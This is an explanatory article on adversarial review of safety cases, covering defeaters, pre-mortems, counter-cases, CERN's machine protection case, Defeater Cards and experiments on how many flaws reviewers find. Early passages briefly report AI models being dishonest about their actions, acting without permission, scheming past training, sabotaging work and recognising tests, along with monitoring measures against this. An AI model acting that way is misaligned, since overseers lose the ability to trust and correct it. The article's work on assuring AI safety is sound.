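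Behaviour also does not always improve from one version to the next. In September 2026 OpenAI dropped the planned release of GPT-6.1 Astra. The model had done worse than its predecessor on honesty about its own actions and on asking permission before going further with a task, according to the Wall Street Journal, which thezvi quotes in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*.

### How do the authors of these safety cases propose to find doubts?

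*Assessing confidence in frontier AI safety cases* compares the search to a trial. Developers argue as strongly as they can that the model is safe, and other people try just as hard to show that it isn't. The paper proposes these stages:

1. The company puts together a team that includes at least security experts, safety engineers and AI specialists.
2. The team attacks its own argument in regular sessions. One exercise is the pre-mortem, in which people imagine that the safety case has failed and ask for the most likely reason.
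3. Colleagues who did not work on the safety case look for further defeaters.
4. Outsiders do the same.

The team revises the argument after each round of criticism and records whatever it can't resolve as residual doubt. The paper also has a checklist, which partly repeats the general lists of fallacies. Its questions about bias are better suited to inability arguments. In one example, a team notices that its proxy task is unusually hard and replaces it with an easier one. Another entry is whether separate safety cases for the same model make compatible assumptions. A reviewer who reads only the cyber case would not be able to tell.

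The paper also estimates the probability of each of the template's eight defeaters, to help decide which to investigate first. Language models acted as a panel of experts, and the procedure was run ten times. Seven defeaters were rated between 62 and 73 per cent likely to hold. The eighth, that a model could scheme its way past the further training, was rated 19 per cent likely. The results varied little between runs, but that shows only that the procedure is repeatable, and the estimates cannot reveal defeaters missing from the list. The paper also calculates that an argument with only seven independent parts needs 99.3 per cent confidence in each to reach 95 per cent overall. With doubts this large, the template could not support a deployment as it stands, and the paper offers it only as a proof of concept.

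A newer proposal, *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026), collects defeaters by checking whether the argument is logically valid, by drafting it under the rules for building blocks, and by inheriting the doubts about any other safety case it builds on. Each defeater goes into a table with the part of the argument it threatens and, in the published examples, a status and a rating. One entry, rated high and still unresolved, is that an AI could act faster than its overseers can respond, even if it is bad at hiding. Inheriting doubts makes sense for frontier models because developers release new versions often and reuse much of the old argument.

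The reviewers of Google DeepMind's safety case recommend another technique, the counter-case. This is a complete argument, with its own claims and evidence, that the safety case doesn't justify deployment. They wrote three, which criticise the tests, the reliance on human oversight, and the lack of any evidence about the company's processes and organisation. A reviewer who checks the safety case step by step could easily miss the last problem, because the argument has no branch about processes and organisation.

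Developers have begun to adopt safety cases as well. On 28 September 2026, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* called for structured safety documentation before any frontier reinforcement learning run continues. (In reinforcement learning, a model attempts tasks and training rewards its successes.) OpenAI calls full safety cases an "aspirational north star". Its guidelines cover technical safeguards, operations and incident investigation, and it expects them to change. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways* lists some of the measures: tracking whether models recognise tests and setting limits that block a run, hiding the model's reasoning from automated graders, attacking the test environment to find gaps, and storing records that nobody can alter.

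A reviewer can negate these as with the AMLAS instructions, for example "unless the graders saw the model's reasoning". The limit on recognising tests needs particular care, because a developer could meet it with a model that recognises tests less often or with one that gives fewer signs of recognising them.

By 18 November OpenAI had introduced safety cases and required a safety review before a model could move to the next stage. OpenAI relies more on isolation and monitoring during training, and more on the model's own behaviour and system-level controls once the model has wider access. A doubt can therefore become more serious even if the model doesn't change. For example, a tendency to act without permission may be tolerable in a sealed test environment but unacceptable on a customer's computer. Reviewers therefore have to reopen the doubts they accepted at the previous stage.

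## How is an adversarial review session run?

An adversarial review session is a meeting in which the author of a safety case answers reviewers who are trying to defeat it. The reviewers draw their doubts from checklists, critical questions and guidewords. The participants then decide whether each doubt is right, what the author will do about it, and what to record.

Kelly (2007) divides a review into four steps. Reviewers first make sure they understand the argument. They then check its form, for example whether every claim has some support, and then whether the wording is clear enough to judge. Finally, they try to defeat the argument. Leaving criticism until last saves time, because if it is unclear whether "complete its mission" includes the flight home, some reviewers may attack a claim the author never made.

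Viger, Joyce and colleagues, in *Assessing the Usefulness of Assurance Cases*, describe a safety case for the machine protection system of the Large Hadron Collider, CERN's particle accelerator. One of the collider's beams has the destructive force of an aircraft carrier moving at 12 knots. The protection system detects stray particles and steers the beams into a block of graphite before they do damage. Three engineers from the Canadian consultancy Critical Systems Labs and a doctoral student wrote the safety case using eliminative argumentation, in which authors write doubts into the argument and gain confidence as they remove them.

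The consultancy had used the method before. In 2020 Simon Diemert and Jeff Joyce reported on its use in seven industrial safety cases, four for cars, two for railways and one for an industrial control system. The cases ranged from 14 to 513 elements. Diemert and Joyce found that the method increased confidence and helped independent assessors, but they presented these lessons informally. Unlike the CERN case, which has 506 elements, the full safety cases aren't public.

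### Before the meeting

A session on the drone's battery claim would need the argument's author, a pilot, a mechanic, a battery specialist, an engineer from another project, a note-taker and a chair with no stake in the argument. Everyone should read the same version of the argument, the evidence itself and the open entries in the hazard log. At CERN, the team spent two weeks on the system's public documents before dividing up the work.

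The chair can ask everyone to send in written doubts a day or two before the session. This shows who has done the reading, which nobody checked for the Nimrod's independent adviser. It may also show whether the reviewers are ready. According to *Assurance Case Arguments in the Large*, an earlier report on the CERN project by Millet, Diemert and colleagues, the team tracked how fast its members were adding new doubts and used that rate to judge when they understood the system well enough to ask CERN's experts searching questions.

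If the argument is still being written, its author can review the claims one level at a time, starting from the top, as Hawkins recommends in *Developing Compelling Safety Cases*. After dividing the top claim into sub-claims, the author looks for challenges to that division and answers them before writing the next level. Serious doubts then come up while the engineers can still change the design.

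If the argument is already complete, the group can begin with the doubts that its authors couldn't settle. The CERN authors each wrote the branch for one of the four main subsystems and met twice a week for about two hours. They mainly discussed the doubts left open in each branch, because a colleague who knew another subsystem could often answer them. For example, the person who wrote the beam dump branch could show that the absorbers withstand a normal beam, but the answer to "unless the beam is abnormal" was in the monitoring branch. The team ended up with six links between branches, all placed beneath a doubt.

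### Raising doubts alone

People working in a group tend to produce fewer ideas than the same number of people working separately. In 1987 the psychologists Michael Diehl and Wolfgang Stroebe reviewed 22 experiments that compared the two. In 18 of them, the people working separately came up with more distinct ideas in total, and the four exceptions all used pairs. Diehl and Stroebe's own experiments pointed to waiting as the main cause. Only one person can speak at a time, and the others forget or drop their ideas while they wait.

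Most of these experiments gave students open questions that anybody could answer, whereas a doubt about a battery test takes some knowledge. But reviewers have to wait their turn as well, so the finding probably carries over. It supports the following order for the meeting:

1. Everyone spends ten minutes writing down doubts about one claim, in silence, and adds them to the ones they sent in.
2. Each person in turn reads out one doubt, until nobody has any left. The author doesn't reply yet.
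3. The note-taker merges duplicates but records how many people raised each doubt separately.
4. The author answers the doubts one at a time.
5. The chair asks whether any of the doubts could be true together.

The last step is included because discussion helped to connect doubts at CERN, and it could do the same for the drone. Suppose the mechanic has written that the battery is old, and the pilot has written that the software lands the drone when 20 per cent of the charge is left. The route uses 60 per cent. Either problem alone leaves enough charge, since the bench test put the old battery's charge at about 76 per cent of a new one's, and the landing rule leaves 70 per cent (90 minus 20). Together, they leave less than the route needs.

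But both doubts apply to the same flight. The drone can use 70 per cent of a battery that has 85 per cent of its original capacity, which is 59.5 per cent of a new one and just short of what the flight needs. If the note-taker writes the remaining margin on a whiteboard and updates it after each answer, nobody can use the same margin to answer two doubts.

### Imagining that the drone has already failed

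The silent writing can start from an imagined failure, as in a pre-mortem. The chair says, "The drone came down in a field 500 metres short of home. Write down why," instead of asking whether this could happen.

The usual evidence for the pre-mortem is an experiment by Deborah Mitchell, Edward Russo and Nancy Pennington, published in 1989. They asked people to explain events, and varied whether the event was in the past or the future and whether its outcome was certain. People gave more reasons when the outcome was certain, while the event's timing mattered much less. Gary Klein, the psychologist who popularised the pre-mortem, described the result as a 30 per cent improvement in correctly identifying the reasons for future outcomes. This overstates the finding, because the experiment examined the number and kind of reasons people gave and could not test whether they were correct.

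The finding suggests that the chair should state the failure as a fact and needn't worry much about the tense. The method may also steer reviewers towards one kind of doubt, since a crashed drone brings to mind causes of a hazard, such as wind, cold and loose connectors. To get doubts about the evidence, the chair can instead say that the drone landed safely but an inspector has rejected the safety case. Reviewers would then have reason to think of missing flight logs or a certificate for the wrong monitor.

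### How can the author reply?

Hawkins lists five ways to answer a challenge and illustrates them with an insulin pump. The last column of the table applies them to the battery.

| Reply | Insulin pump | Drone battery |
|---|---|---|
| Rebut the challenge | Somebody might modify the pump. Tests before release show that nobody can tamper with it. | The monitor may be out of calibration. A technician checked it against a second instrument last week. |
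| Change the system or the argument | Allergic reactions are missing from the hazard log. The developers add them, with a new claim. | The landing software leaves too little charge. The operator now requires a full battery at take-off. |
| Add an argument for confidence | The design document may not match the pump. The developers cite the document's authors, its reviewers and the way they control changes. | The logs may omit flights that pilots cut short. The operator shows that the drone records every flight automatically. |
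| Add an argument about operation | Staff may use the pump in unplanned ways. The developers cite training and will add audits. | Pilots may take off without a full battery. Supervisors check the pre-flight sheets. |
| Monitor | The hazard log may be incomplete. Users report new hazards. | The battery will go on ageing. Pilots record the charge left after every landing. |

The five replies are useful because they rule out a mere promise to look into the doubt, but their quality varies. The reply about the design document relies on who wrote the document and how. A sceptical reviewer could ask the developers to take ten pumps off the production line and compare them with the document, which would test the doubt directly. The evidence against tampering also comes from the developers, and it covers only the kinds of tampering they thought of.

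Hawkins has developers challenge their own argument before an independent review, partly because developers who leave criticism to others think only about the positive side of their argument. But people who criticise their own work are limited by the knowledge they used to write it, so the independent review is still needed, though it will probably raise fewer easy doubts. Hawkins has not yet tested the method on larger examples or with independent developers.

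He also warns against listing trivial challenges and accepts that some levels of an argument will have no serious ones. A chair could apply this by asking what would change if a challenge were correct. If nothing would, the note-taker records the challenge in one line and the group moves on.

### Closing a doubt, accepting it or carrying it forward

By the end of the session, each doubt should be closed, accepted or open. A closed doubt has an answer that somebody can check. An accepted doubt has no complete answer, but a named person with the authority to decide has allowed the system to operate anyway. An open doubt goes forward to the next session with a date and a person responsible. Millet and colleagues report that the CERN team made a similar distinction, marking a doubt "residual" if it was unresolved but acceptable and "undeveloped" if no resolution was available.

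The author shouldn't be the one who closes doubts, because they may dismiss relevant ones, as happened at CERN. The team there sorted its 105 doubts about the safety case by how well the public documents dealt with them, and dismissed three as irrelevant. Five other engineers also spent two weeks reviewing the argument. Three senior CERN experts then went through the list and decided that two of the three dismissed doubts were relevant, although the machine already had measures against them.

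The experts moved 27 of the 105 doubts to another category, mostly because they could explain a protection that the team hadn't understood or found. Of the 15 doubts the team had left unresolved or unexplored, the experts settled five and confirmed ten as relevant. They also turned three of the team's claims into doubts and added one doubt of their own, about whether the monitors process the beam's energy correctly. They may have added so few because they were checking a finished list. CERN staff co-authored the paper, so they weren't independent judges of the result.

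The two reports on the project describe the ten remaining doubts differently. Millet and colleagues call them unmitigated risks in the machine protection system. Viger and colleagues write only that the public documents didn't cover them, so CERN may deal with them in internal documents. A note-taker can avoid this ambiguity by recording whether the group found no protection or found no document that describes one.

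Where the note-taker attaches a doubt also matters. In the SCSC Assurance Case Working Group's *GSN Community Standard* (2021), a dashed arrow points from a challenge to the part of the argument it threatens, and a cross marks whatever the challenge defeats. The group warns that people easily attach a challenge to sound evidence when the fault is in the inference drawn from it. For example, the drone's flight logs are accurate, but they come from flights with new batteries. A cross on the logs would suggest that somebody has to collect them again, when the argument's author only needs to correct for the battery's age.

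Hawkins wants to keep the history of challenges and replies even after the author has dealt with them. Leaving all of it in the diagram would make the main argument hard to see, so he suggests that the software show or hide it on request.

### Three ways of organising opposition

An independent assessor is someone who had no part in writing the argument. Hawkins counts colleagues from the same company as independent, as well as auditors, regulators and customers. Their main advantage is knowledge from elsewhere, such as a problem with a similar system, and they are more likely to notice an assumption that everyone on the project shares. However, they depend on what the author shows them. An assessor who receives only the argument can criticise its logic but can't find out that the drone's propellers are new.

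The chair can appoint a devil's advocate, a member of the group who argues against the claim. This takes almost no extra effort, and it gives a junior engineer permission to attack a senior colleague's work. But in a 2001 study by the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues, groups found more and better solutions when someone sincerely disagreed than when someone played devil's advocate. In a related experiment, facing a devil's advocate led people to think up more arguments for the view they already held.

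These groups discussed problems that needed no specialist knowledge, and Nemeth's team did not measure how many faults anybody found. A doubt about a battery can also turn out to be true even if the person who raised it didn't believe it. So the experiments don't show that a devil's advocate is useless in a safety review, but they do suggest looking for a sincere doubter first. Before the meeting, the chair can privately ask each reviewer how confident they are in the top claim, then let the least confident one speak first. If everyone is equally confident, an assigned opponent is better than none.

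A counter-case, which Google DeepMind's reviewers recommended, takes the most work. In Assurance 2.0, Bloomfield and colleagues let reviewers develop any doubt into a smaller case that confirms or refutes the doubt. They also support the full version of eliminative argumentation, a negative argument that tries to refute every reason why the top claim could be false.

A counter-case for the drone would claim that it can't complete the mission on a 90 per cent charge. Its sub-claims would cover the battery's lost capacity, the landing reserve and the route's consumption, with the bench test, the software's settings and the flight logs as evidence. The opponents have to meet the same standard as the author, who could object, for instance, that 59.5 and 60 are too close for a single bench test to separate. That objection would rebut the counter-case, but the safety case would still have a problem,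 because it has to show that the charge is enough.

The three can be combined, since an independent assessor can write the counter-case. Writing one for every claim would take too long, so it makes most sense for the top claim and for any claim with a thin margin. For the rest, a list of doubts from people who didn't write the argument is probably enough.

### An outside review of an AI developer's risk report

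Some AI developers now ask outsiders to review their risk reports. In October 2025 Anthropic published a pilot report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4 would sabotage work it was given, for example by undermining safety research. Anthropic published two reviews with the report, one by METR and one by an internal team that hadn't written it. METR agreed with the main conclusion that the risk was very low but not negligible, although it disagreed with parts of the argument.

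METR accepted the claim partly for reasons that were not in the argument. In a review session, the note-taker should write down such reasons and ask the author to add them. Otherwise the next version of the safety case will keep the weak argument and cite the reviewer's agreement as support.

### Defeater Cards

Meeting minutes are a poor place to keep doubts because people rarely look at them a year later. In June 2026, Gohar and colleagues proposed cards that give each doubt its own record. They derived 16 criteria from the literature and grouped them into five themes.

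| Theme | What the record should contain |
|---|---|
| Provenance | How people found the doubt; what triggered it; which version and phase of the project it belongs to |
| Auditability | The contributors' expertise; a trail of what they added and challenged |
| Justification and scope | The reason for raising, prioritising or dismissing it; its assumptions; its severity and likelihood; the conditions in which it applies; the component it affects |
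| Mitigation | The measures taken and their limits; monitoring, and what would reopen the doubt; the remaining risk; how reliable the measures and their evidence are |
| Dialectic reasoning | The exchange of challenges and replies; the status and the decisions at each review |

The card arranges this under six questions: what, why, who, when, where and how. A line above the questions lists the identifier, tag, defeater type, version, date and status, and there is space for comments below. The "who" part records professional background but not names, to protect privacy.

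The first case study is a drone that has to detect and avoid other aircraft using radar, a camera and the position signals that aircraft broadcast. The safety case assumed that several sensors make detection more reliable. The doubt on the card is that when the sensors disagree, the system keeps switching between "avoid" and "ignore". Under "why", the card records that combining badly calibrated sensors makes their errors worse, so the supposed protection is part of the problem. That explanation would hardly have fit in a one-line "unless" sentence.

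The same card also shows that a form can be completely filled in and still leave a gap. Its remedy is to stop the camera from pointing near the sun. That deals with glare, but not with partial cloud and radar clutter, which the card also lists as triggers, or with calibration, which it lists as the cause of the underlying weakness. The card also lists delays of more than 1.5 seconds as violating a 2-second limit, although a delay between 1.5 and 2 seconds is within the limit. A reviewer can spot both problems because the trigger, the cause and the remedy are on one page.

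The second case study is a DNA circuit that is supposed to register the order in which its inputs arrive. Circuits of this kind could one day control drug delivery. The circuit's timing drifted in the laboratory because, according to the card, its tolerances had been calculated for ideal conditions. The drift appeared consistently when the short stretches where strands attach to each other were six or seven units long. The remedy sets their length at five to seven units, which still includes the lengths that drifted, and also controls the concentration of the inputs. Controlling the concentration may have been what fixed the drift, but a reader can't tell from the card.

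Gohar and colleagues chose and filled in both examples themselves, and have published 12 more cards from seven systems. They report that writing cards exposed how little they knew about the conditions of use, and that several defeaters in the literature amount to "unless it doesn't work". They suggest starting with projects where one team develops a system and another maintains it. There has been no user study, so nobody knows whether other engineers would fill in the cards as carefully, or how long each card would take them. Gohar and colleagues also warn of "defeater hacking", in which a team leaves out or mislabels doubts to make its case look robust.

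Here is a card for the doubt that the mechanic and the pilot produced together, with invented details.

| Part of the card | Entry |
|---|---|
| Metadata | BAT-07; battery capacity; contextual; version 1; 5 October 2026; open |
| What? | Affects the step "90 is more than 60, so the drone has enough charge". Unless the battery's age and the landing reserve together leave less than the route needs. Source: two separate doubts, combined in a review session. |
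| Why? | The drone can use 59.5 per cent of a new battery's energy and the route takes 60. Assumes that the bench test represents a flight. Severity: high, because the drone would land before finishing. |
| Who? | A pilot, a mechanic and a battery engineer. No automated tools. |
| When? | On any flight with this battery that starts at 90 per cent or less. Gets worse with every charge. Phase: operation. |
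| Where? | The battery and the landing software, on the planned route in still air at 20 degrees. |
| How? | Take off only with a full battery, which makes 68 per cent available. Repeat the bench test every 50 charges and retire the battery below 80 per cent. Reliability: one bench test and no test flight. Limitation: the test drew a steady current. Residual risk: at 80 per cent capacity the drone can use 64 per cent, but a headwind that adds a tenth to consumption raises the need to 66. |
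| Comments | The operations manager has to set a wind limit before the next flight. |

The status is still "open" because of the headwind. Without the card, the group might well have agreed on a full battery at take-off and closed the doubt, since that fixes the problem they started with. To fill in the field for residual risk, somebody has to work out what happens when the battery is older and the day is windy.

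The comment about the operations manager is in the last row because the card has no field for who must act next or by when. The Nimrod's hot duct hazard was numbered and listed, but it stayed open. A team that uses these cards should add a field for the name of the person who must act and the deadline.

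## How many flaws do human reviewers find, and do they find the same ones?

Nobody has a complete list of the flaws in a real safety case, so it is hard to know how many a reviewer has missed. One way to estimate this is to have two people review the same argument separately and compare their lists. If the lists are nearly the same, the two have probably found most of what people like them can find, but if the lists hardly overlap, there are probably many more flaws.

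Greenwell and colleagues collected the data needed to compare reviewers' findings, but they used two reviewers to get a fuller list of flaws, not to measure agreement.

### Two reviewers and three safety cases

Two of the authors read each of the three safety cases separately. Each highlighted any reasoning he thought was faulty and wrote a short note explaining why. They then merged their notes and agreed which ones described real fallacies. The 33-fallacy list didn't exist yet, so they named the flaws with descriptions from Damer's textbook. For the two air traffic cases they read mainly the diagrams, which filled nine pages in one and two in the other. The waste store's safety case was 22 pages of bulleted text.

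The number of flaws that both reviewers flagged follows by subtraction. In the first row, for example, 15 + 18 − 29 = 4.

| Safety case | Reviewer A | Reviewer B | Flagged by both | Distinct flaws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reduced vertical separation between aircraft | 15 | 18 | 4 | 29 |
| Whole European airspace | 10 | 8 | 4 | 14 |
| Swiss waste store | 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 |

The waste store has two distinct flaws, not three, because the reviewers later agreed that one of A's flags was a mistake. Across the three cases, only 8 of the 45 flaws were found by both reviewers.

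They also saw different kinds of flaw. This table gives the counts for the two air traffic cases.

| Kind of flaw | Separation: A | B | Distinct | Whole airspace: A | B | Distinct |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Using the wrong reasons | 5 | 15 | 16 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Drawing the wrong conclusion | 3 | 0 | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Red herring (a distracting, irrelevant point) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Misleading or ambiguous language | 2 | 2 | 4 | 2 | 6 | 6 |
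| Hasty generalisation | 4 | 0 | 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Fallacious composition | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Omission of key evidence | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 2 |

Only A reported red herrings, hasty generalisations and wrong conclusions. Greenwell and colleagues suggest that he found a greater variety of flaws because he had more training in logic and argument. But A flagged only two of the six language problems that B flagged in the whole-airspace case. In the separation case, each flagged two ambiguous passages, and all four were different. They agreed completely on only one kind of flaw, fallacious composition (the missing handover between regions).

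Both reviewers thought the waste store's safety case was the most convincing of the three, but the paper lists some weaknesses in it. A panel of experts had chosen which uncertain scenarios to analyse, for example, but the argument left out the scenarios they had rejected. It also included no evidence for the claim that its treatment of uncertainty was conservative. Finding two flaws in 22 pages may mean that the argument was good, or that two people without expert knowledge of radioactive waste couldn't see what was wrong with it.

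### One flaw counted 15 times

More than half of the separation case's 29 flaws are instances of "using the wrong reasons", and all but one of those concern a single inference that the argument repeated, probably the one from the irrelevant premise about flight-crew training. B flagged the inference every time, but A flagged it the first few times and then decided to ignore it.

The table implies that all 15 of B's flags in that row were for this one inference, as were four of A's five. So the four flaws that both reviewers found in the separation case were the same flaw in four places.

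If we count the repeated inference once, A found 12 flaws and B found 4, with one in common, which makes 15 distinct flaws. B then found a third as many flaws as A, rather than more. The share of flaws that were fallacies of relevance also drops, from the two-thirds that Greenwell and colleagues observed in this argument to 6 out of 15.

The argument's author needs to know every place where the inference occurs, because each one needs a repair. But someone measuring reviewers' skill should count the problem once, because spotting it again takes no more skill, and A skipped the later instances on purpose.

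If it is counted once, the reviewers share 5 of the 31 flaws across the three cases, which is still about one in six.

### Estimating what both reviewers missed

*Are the perspectives really different?* (Regnell, Runeson and Thelin, 2000) describes how software engineers have used a method called capture-recapture to estimate how many defects remain in a document after several people have read it. Biologists use the same method to estimate the number of fish in a lake. They catch some, mark them, put them back and catch some more. If half of the second catch is marked, the first catch was probably about half of the fish.

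In the whole-airspace case, B found eight flaws and A found four of those eight. If A also found about half of all the flaws in the argument, then his ten flaws are half of the total, and the total is about 20. In general, if the reviewers find a and b flaws and share m of them:

estimated total = a × b / m

Here that is 10 × 8 / 4 = 20. The reviewers found 14 distinct flaws, or 70 per cent, and missed about six.

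The same calculation for the separation case gives an estimate of 15 × 18 / 4, or about 67 flaws, of which the reviewers found 43 per cent. Counting the repeated inference once reduces the estimate to 12 × 4 / 1 = 48, of which they found 31 per cent. The waste store has no estimate because the reviewers found no flaw in common, so the formula would divide by zero.

These figures are uncertain even if the method is right. If the reviewers had shared two flaws instead of one in the separation case, the figure would have been 24, not 48. In the whole-airspace case, three shared flaws would have given 27 and five would have given 16.

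The method also makes assumptions that don't hold here, such as that all flaws are equally easy to find. In the battery argument, almost any reviewer will ask whether the monitor is calibrated, but few will think of a missed waypoint. Suppose an argument has 20 obvious flaws, which each reviewer finds 80 per cent of the time, and 40 subtle ones, which each finds 10 per cent of the time. On average, two reviewers will find 20 flaws each and have about 13.2 in common, mostly obvious ones. The estimated total is 20 × 20 / 13.2, or about 30. Together the reviewers have found about 27 flaws, so they would think they had found nearly 90 per cent of them, when the argument actually has 60.

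The estimate also assumes that the reviewers work independently, so that A's finding a flaw makes B neither more nor less likely to find it. Reviewers with different strengths violate this assumption, which makes the estimate too high. Suppose an argument has 15 flaws of wording and 15 of missing evidence. One reviewer finds 80 per cent of the first kind and 20 per cent of the second, and the other does the reverse. Each finds 15 flaws, and they share only 4.8 on average, so the estimate is about 47 when the real number is 30. Together they have found 84 per cent of the flaws but would believe they had found about half. A pilot and a mechanic reviewing the drone's battery argument would probably overestimate in the same way.

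Both problems affect Greenwell and colleagues' data. A's training in logic made the two lists less alike, so the estimates may be too high. But the reviewers also worked on the same project, used the same literature on fallacies and lacked expert knowledge of the systems, so they probably overlooked some of the same flaws, which would make the estimates too low. Three tallies are too little data to tell which effect is larger.

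The calculation also treats every flag as a real flaw. Two reviewers seldom make the same mistake, so mistaken flags make the overlap look smaller and the estimate too high. If two of the flags that only A raised in the whole-airspace case were mistaken, the estimate would drop from 20 to 16. The reviewers checked each other's flags and removed one from the waste store's list as a result, but no outsider did.

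### What the tallies can still show

Some conclusions don't depend on the formula. If the flaws on the merged list are real, the argument contains at least that many, so a reviewer's share of the merged list is an upper limit on the share of all flaws that he found. In the whole-airspace case, A found at most 71 per cent of the flaws and B at most 57 per cent. In the separation case, with the repeated inference counted once, A found at most 80 per cent and B at most 27 per cent. With B as the only reviewer in that case, the operator would have missed 11 of the 15 known flaws.

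The team can also test the estimate with a third reviewer. If the whole-airspace argument has 20 flaws, A found half of them and B found 40 per cent. A third reviewer of about the same ability should find two or three of the six that A and B both missed. If she finds eight new ones, the estimate was too low, and the team should look for more reviewers with backgrounds like hers.

A measure of agreement such as Cohen's kappa wouldn't help here, because it also needs the number of steps that both reviewers considered sound, and nobody counted those.

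### Are there other experiments on safety arguments?

There are very few controlled trials. Greenwell and colleagues planned some to compare reviewers who had their fallacy taxonomy with reviewers who didn't, but no results seem to have been published. The 2005 version of their paper demonstrates the taxonomy on the same three safety cases, but they had already looked for fallacies in those cases, so the demonstration can't show whether the taxonomy helps reviewers.

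*Support for argument structures review and assessment* (Cyra and Górski, 2011) presents structured arguments as a way to make expert judgement explicit, so that people rely on it only where they can trust it. Methods of this kind have reviewers rate how convincing each part of an argument is and then combine the ratings. Experiments on these ratings are useful, but they don't count missed flaws, because a reviewer who overlooks a flaw will rate that step too highly.

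The reviews of the CERN and Google DeepMind safety cases each produced one list of doubts, with no independent second list, and the York trials of dialogue software didn't count doubts. Nobody appears to have given two groups of reviewers different techniques for finding known flaws in the same safety argument, then counted what each group found. The evidence on how many flaws people find in a real safety argument therefore comes mainly from two reviewers who read three documents twenty years ago.

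### Experiments on software inspection

Software engineers have run this kind of experiment on requirements specifications. A requirements specification describes what a program has to do, and the program's customers and developers agree on it before anyone writes code. In an inspection, several people look for faults in the specification separately, then meet to combine their lists.

The best-known comparison is by Porter, Votta and Basili (1995), in *Comparing detection methods for software requirements inspections*. Their reviewers were 48 graduate students in teams of three. Each team inspected two specifications, one for a system that monitors the water level in a steam generator (24 pages, 42 known faults) and one for a car's cruise control (31 pages, 26 known faults). All the faults were in the original documents or were accidentally introduced when the experimenters adapted the documents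 to a standard format.

Each team used one of three methods in a given inspection:

- Unaided reading. The reviewers got a list of fault categories, such as "missing functionality" and "inconsistent information", and no other help.
- A checklist. The reviewers got the same categories, filled out with detailed questions from several companies' checklists. Every member of the team used the whole checklist.
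- Scenarios. Each member got a step-by-step procedure for one class of fault: inconsistent data types, incorrect functions, or missing and ambiguous functions.

The reviewers had two hours to read each specification and another two hours to meet as a team. Porter and Votta, in *Comparing Detection Methods For Software Requirements Inspections*, then repeated the experiment with 18 professional developers at Lucent Technologies, a telecommunications company. The table gives the average share of the known faults that a team found.

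| Reviewers and document | Unaided | Checklist | Scenarios |
|---|---|---|---|
| Students, water level | 43% | 41% | 57% |
| Students, cruise control | 31% | 24% | 45% |
| Professionals, water level | 24% | 17% | 43% |
| Professionals, cruise control | 27% | 15% | 33% |

Scenarios did best in every row. Overall, student teams found 51 per cent of the faults with scenarios and 35 per cent with the other two methods, while the professionals found 38 per cent with scenarios and 21 per cent with the others. The checklist didn't help either group, and the professionals did significantly worse with it than without it, but each figure for the professionals is the average of only two teams.

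The design also had a flaw. Teams that used scenarios for the first document had to use them again for the second, because Porter and colleagues thought reviewers couldn't forget scenarios they had learned. Porter and Votta admit they can't rule out that those teams were better regardless of the method they used.

The scenarios addressed only about half of the faults that the checklist covered. In the student experiment, reviewers who used scenarios still found the faults outside them about as often as the other reviewers did.

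### The replications disagree

Regnell and colleagues collected nine experiments on scenarios, and the results vary a lot. Some used scenarios like Porter's, written for particular classes of fault. Others had each reviewer read from one perspective, as a user, a designer or a tester, and produce something from the document while reading, such as a set of test cases. The table leaves out an experiment in Trondheim that compared two versions of the perspectives.

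| Experiment | Reviewers | Type of scenario | Compared with | Did scenarios find more? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maryland, 1995 | 48, university | Fault classes | Unaided, checklist | Yes |
| Lucent | 18, industry | Fault classes | Unaided, checklist | Yes |
| Bari | 30, university | Fault classes | Unaided, checklist | No |
| Strathclyde | 50, university | Fault classes | Checklist | Only for cruise control |
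| Linköping | 24, university | Fault classes | Checklist | No |
| NASA | 12 and 13, industry | Perspectives | Unaided | Yes, but not for individuals reading NASA's own documents |
| Kaiserslautern | 25 and 26, university | Perspectives | Unaided | Yes |
| Maryland, 1998 | 66, university | Perspectives | Unaided | Yes, but reviewers were less productive |

*A Replicated Experiment to Assess Requirements Inspection Techniques* (Lanubile and Visaggio, 1997) describes the Bari experiment, which used the original experimenters' materials and still found no advantage for scenarios. Lanubile and Visaggio reported difficulties in applying the materials to people with a different culture and different skills. Hayes later analysed the five experiments on fault classes and found their results inconsistent, as Regnell and colleagues summarise. Hayes noticed that the reviewers in Maryland and at Lucent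 were more familiar with the specifications' notation, and that cruise control was more common in American cars than in European ones. Either could explain the inconsistency, but we can't tell which from the data.

Lanubile and Calefato (2004), in *Assessing the Impact of Active Guidance for Defect Detection*, tested whether a scenario's step-by-step instructions help reviewers. They gave 43 graduate students either a scenario or a focused checklist. Both were written for a particular perspective, but only the scenario told the reader what to do step by step. They found no evidence that the steps made reviewers more effective or faster, and the students accepted the focused checklists more readily. Any benefit in the earlier experiments may therefore have come from giving each reviewer a narrower job.

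It is less clear that giving reviewers different roles makes them find different faults. Regnell and colleagues tested this with 30 students, ten in each role, and found no significant difference between the roles in how many faults the students found, how fast they found them or which ones they found. This is consistent with Greenwell's tallies, in which two reviewers without assigned roles found very different flaws. Regnell compared groups of ten, and individual differences largely even out in groups of that size. The result suggests that a team can't count on assigned roles to make its reviewers find different faults.

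### What carries over to safety arguments?

The first finding that probably carries over to safety arguments is that reviewers miss many faults. Teams of three who read a document of about 30 pages for two hours and then discussed it usually found fewer than half of the known faults. They found an even smaller share of all the faults, because the experimenters' list was incomplete, and the Linköping team added to it. There is no obvious reason why a safety argument should be easier to review, and most arguments of that length depend on far more knowledge from outside the document.

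The checklist result is a reason to doubt that handing out a list of fallacies is enough. Porter and Votta blame the generality of the checklist's questions, which cover what to look for but not how to find it. But the experiment didn't test whether a list is better than nothing, because the unaided reviewers also had the fault categories. They were roughly like someone who knows Greenwell's eight groups but hasn't seen the 33 entries. The experiment is therefore evidence that adding detail to a list may not help, and weaker evidence about whether having a list helps at all.

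One scenario for reviewing the battery argument could be to write down every percentage and what it is a percentage of. Another could be to list every flight cited as evidence and check the date, the battery and the load. A reviewer following the first would notice the mismatch between old and new batteries, and a reviewer following the second might notice that all the flights took place in summer. These procedures work because the problem is visible in the argument or its evidence. No procedure of this sort would reveal that the battery can come loose in flight. The inspection experiments provide little evidence about faults of that kind, because a specification's faults are largely visible on the page.

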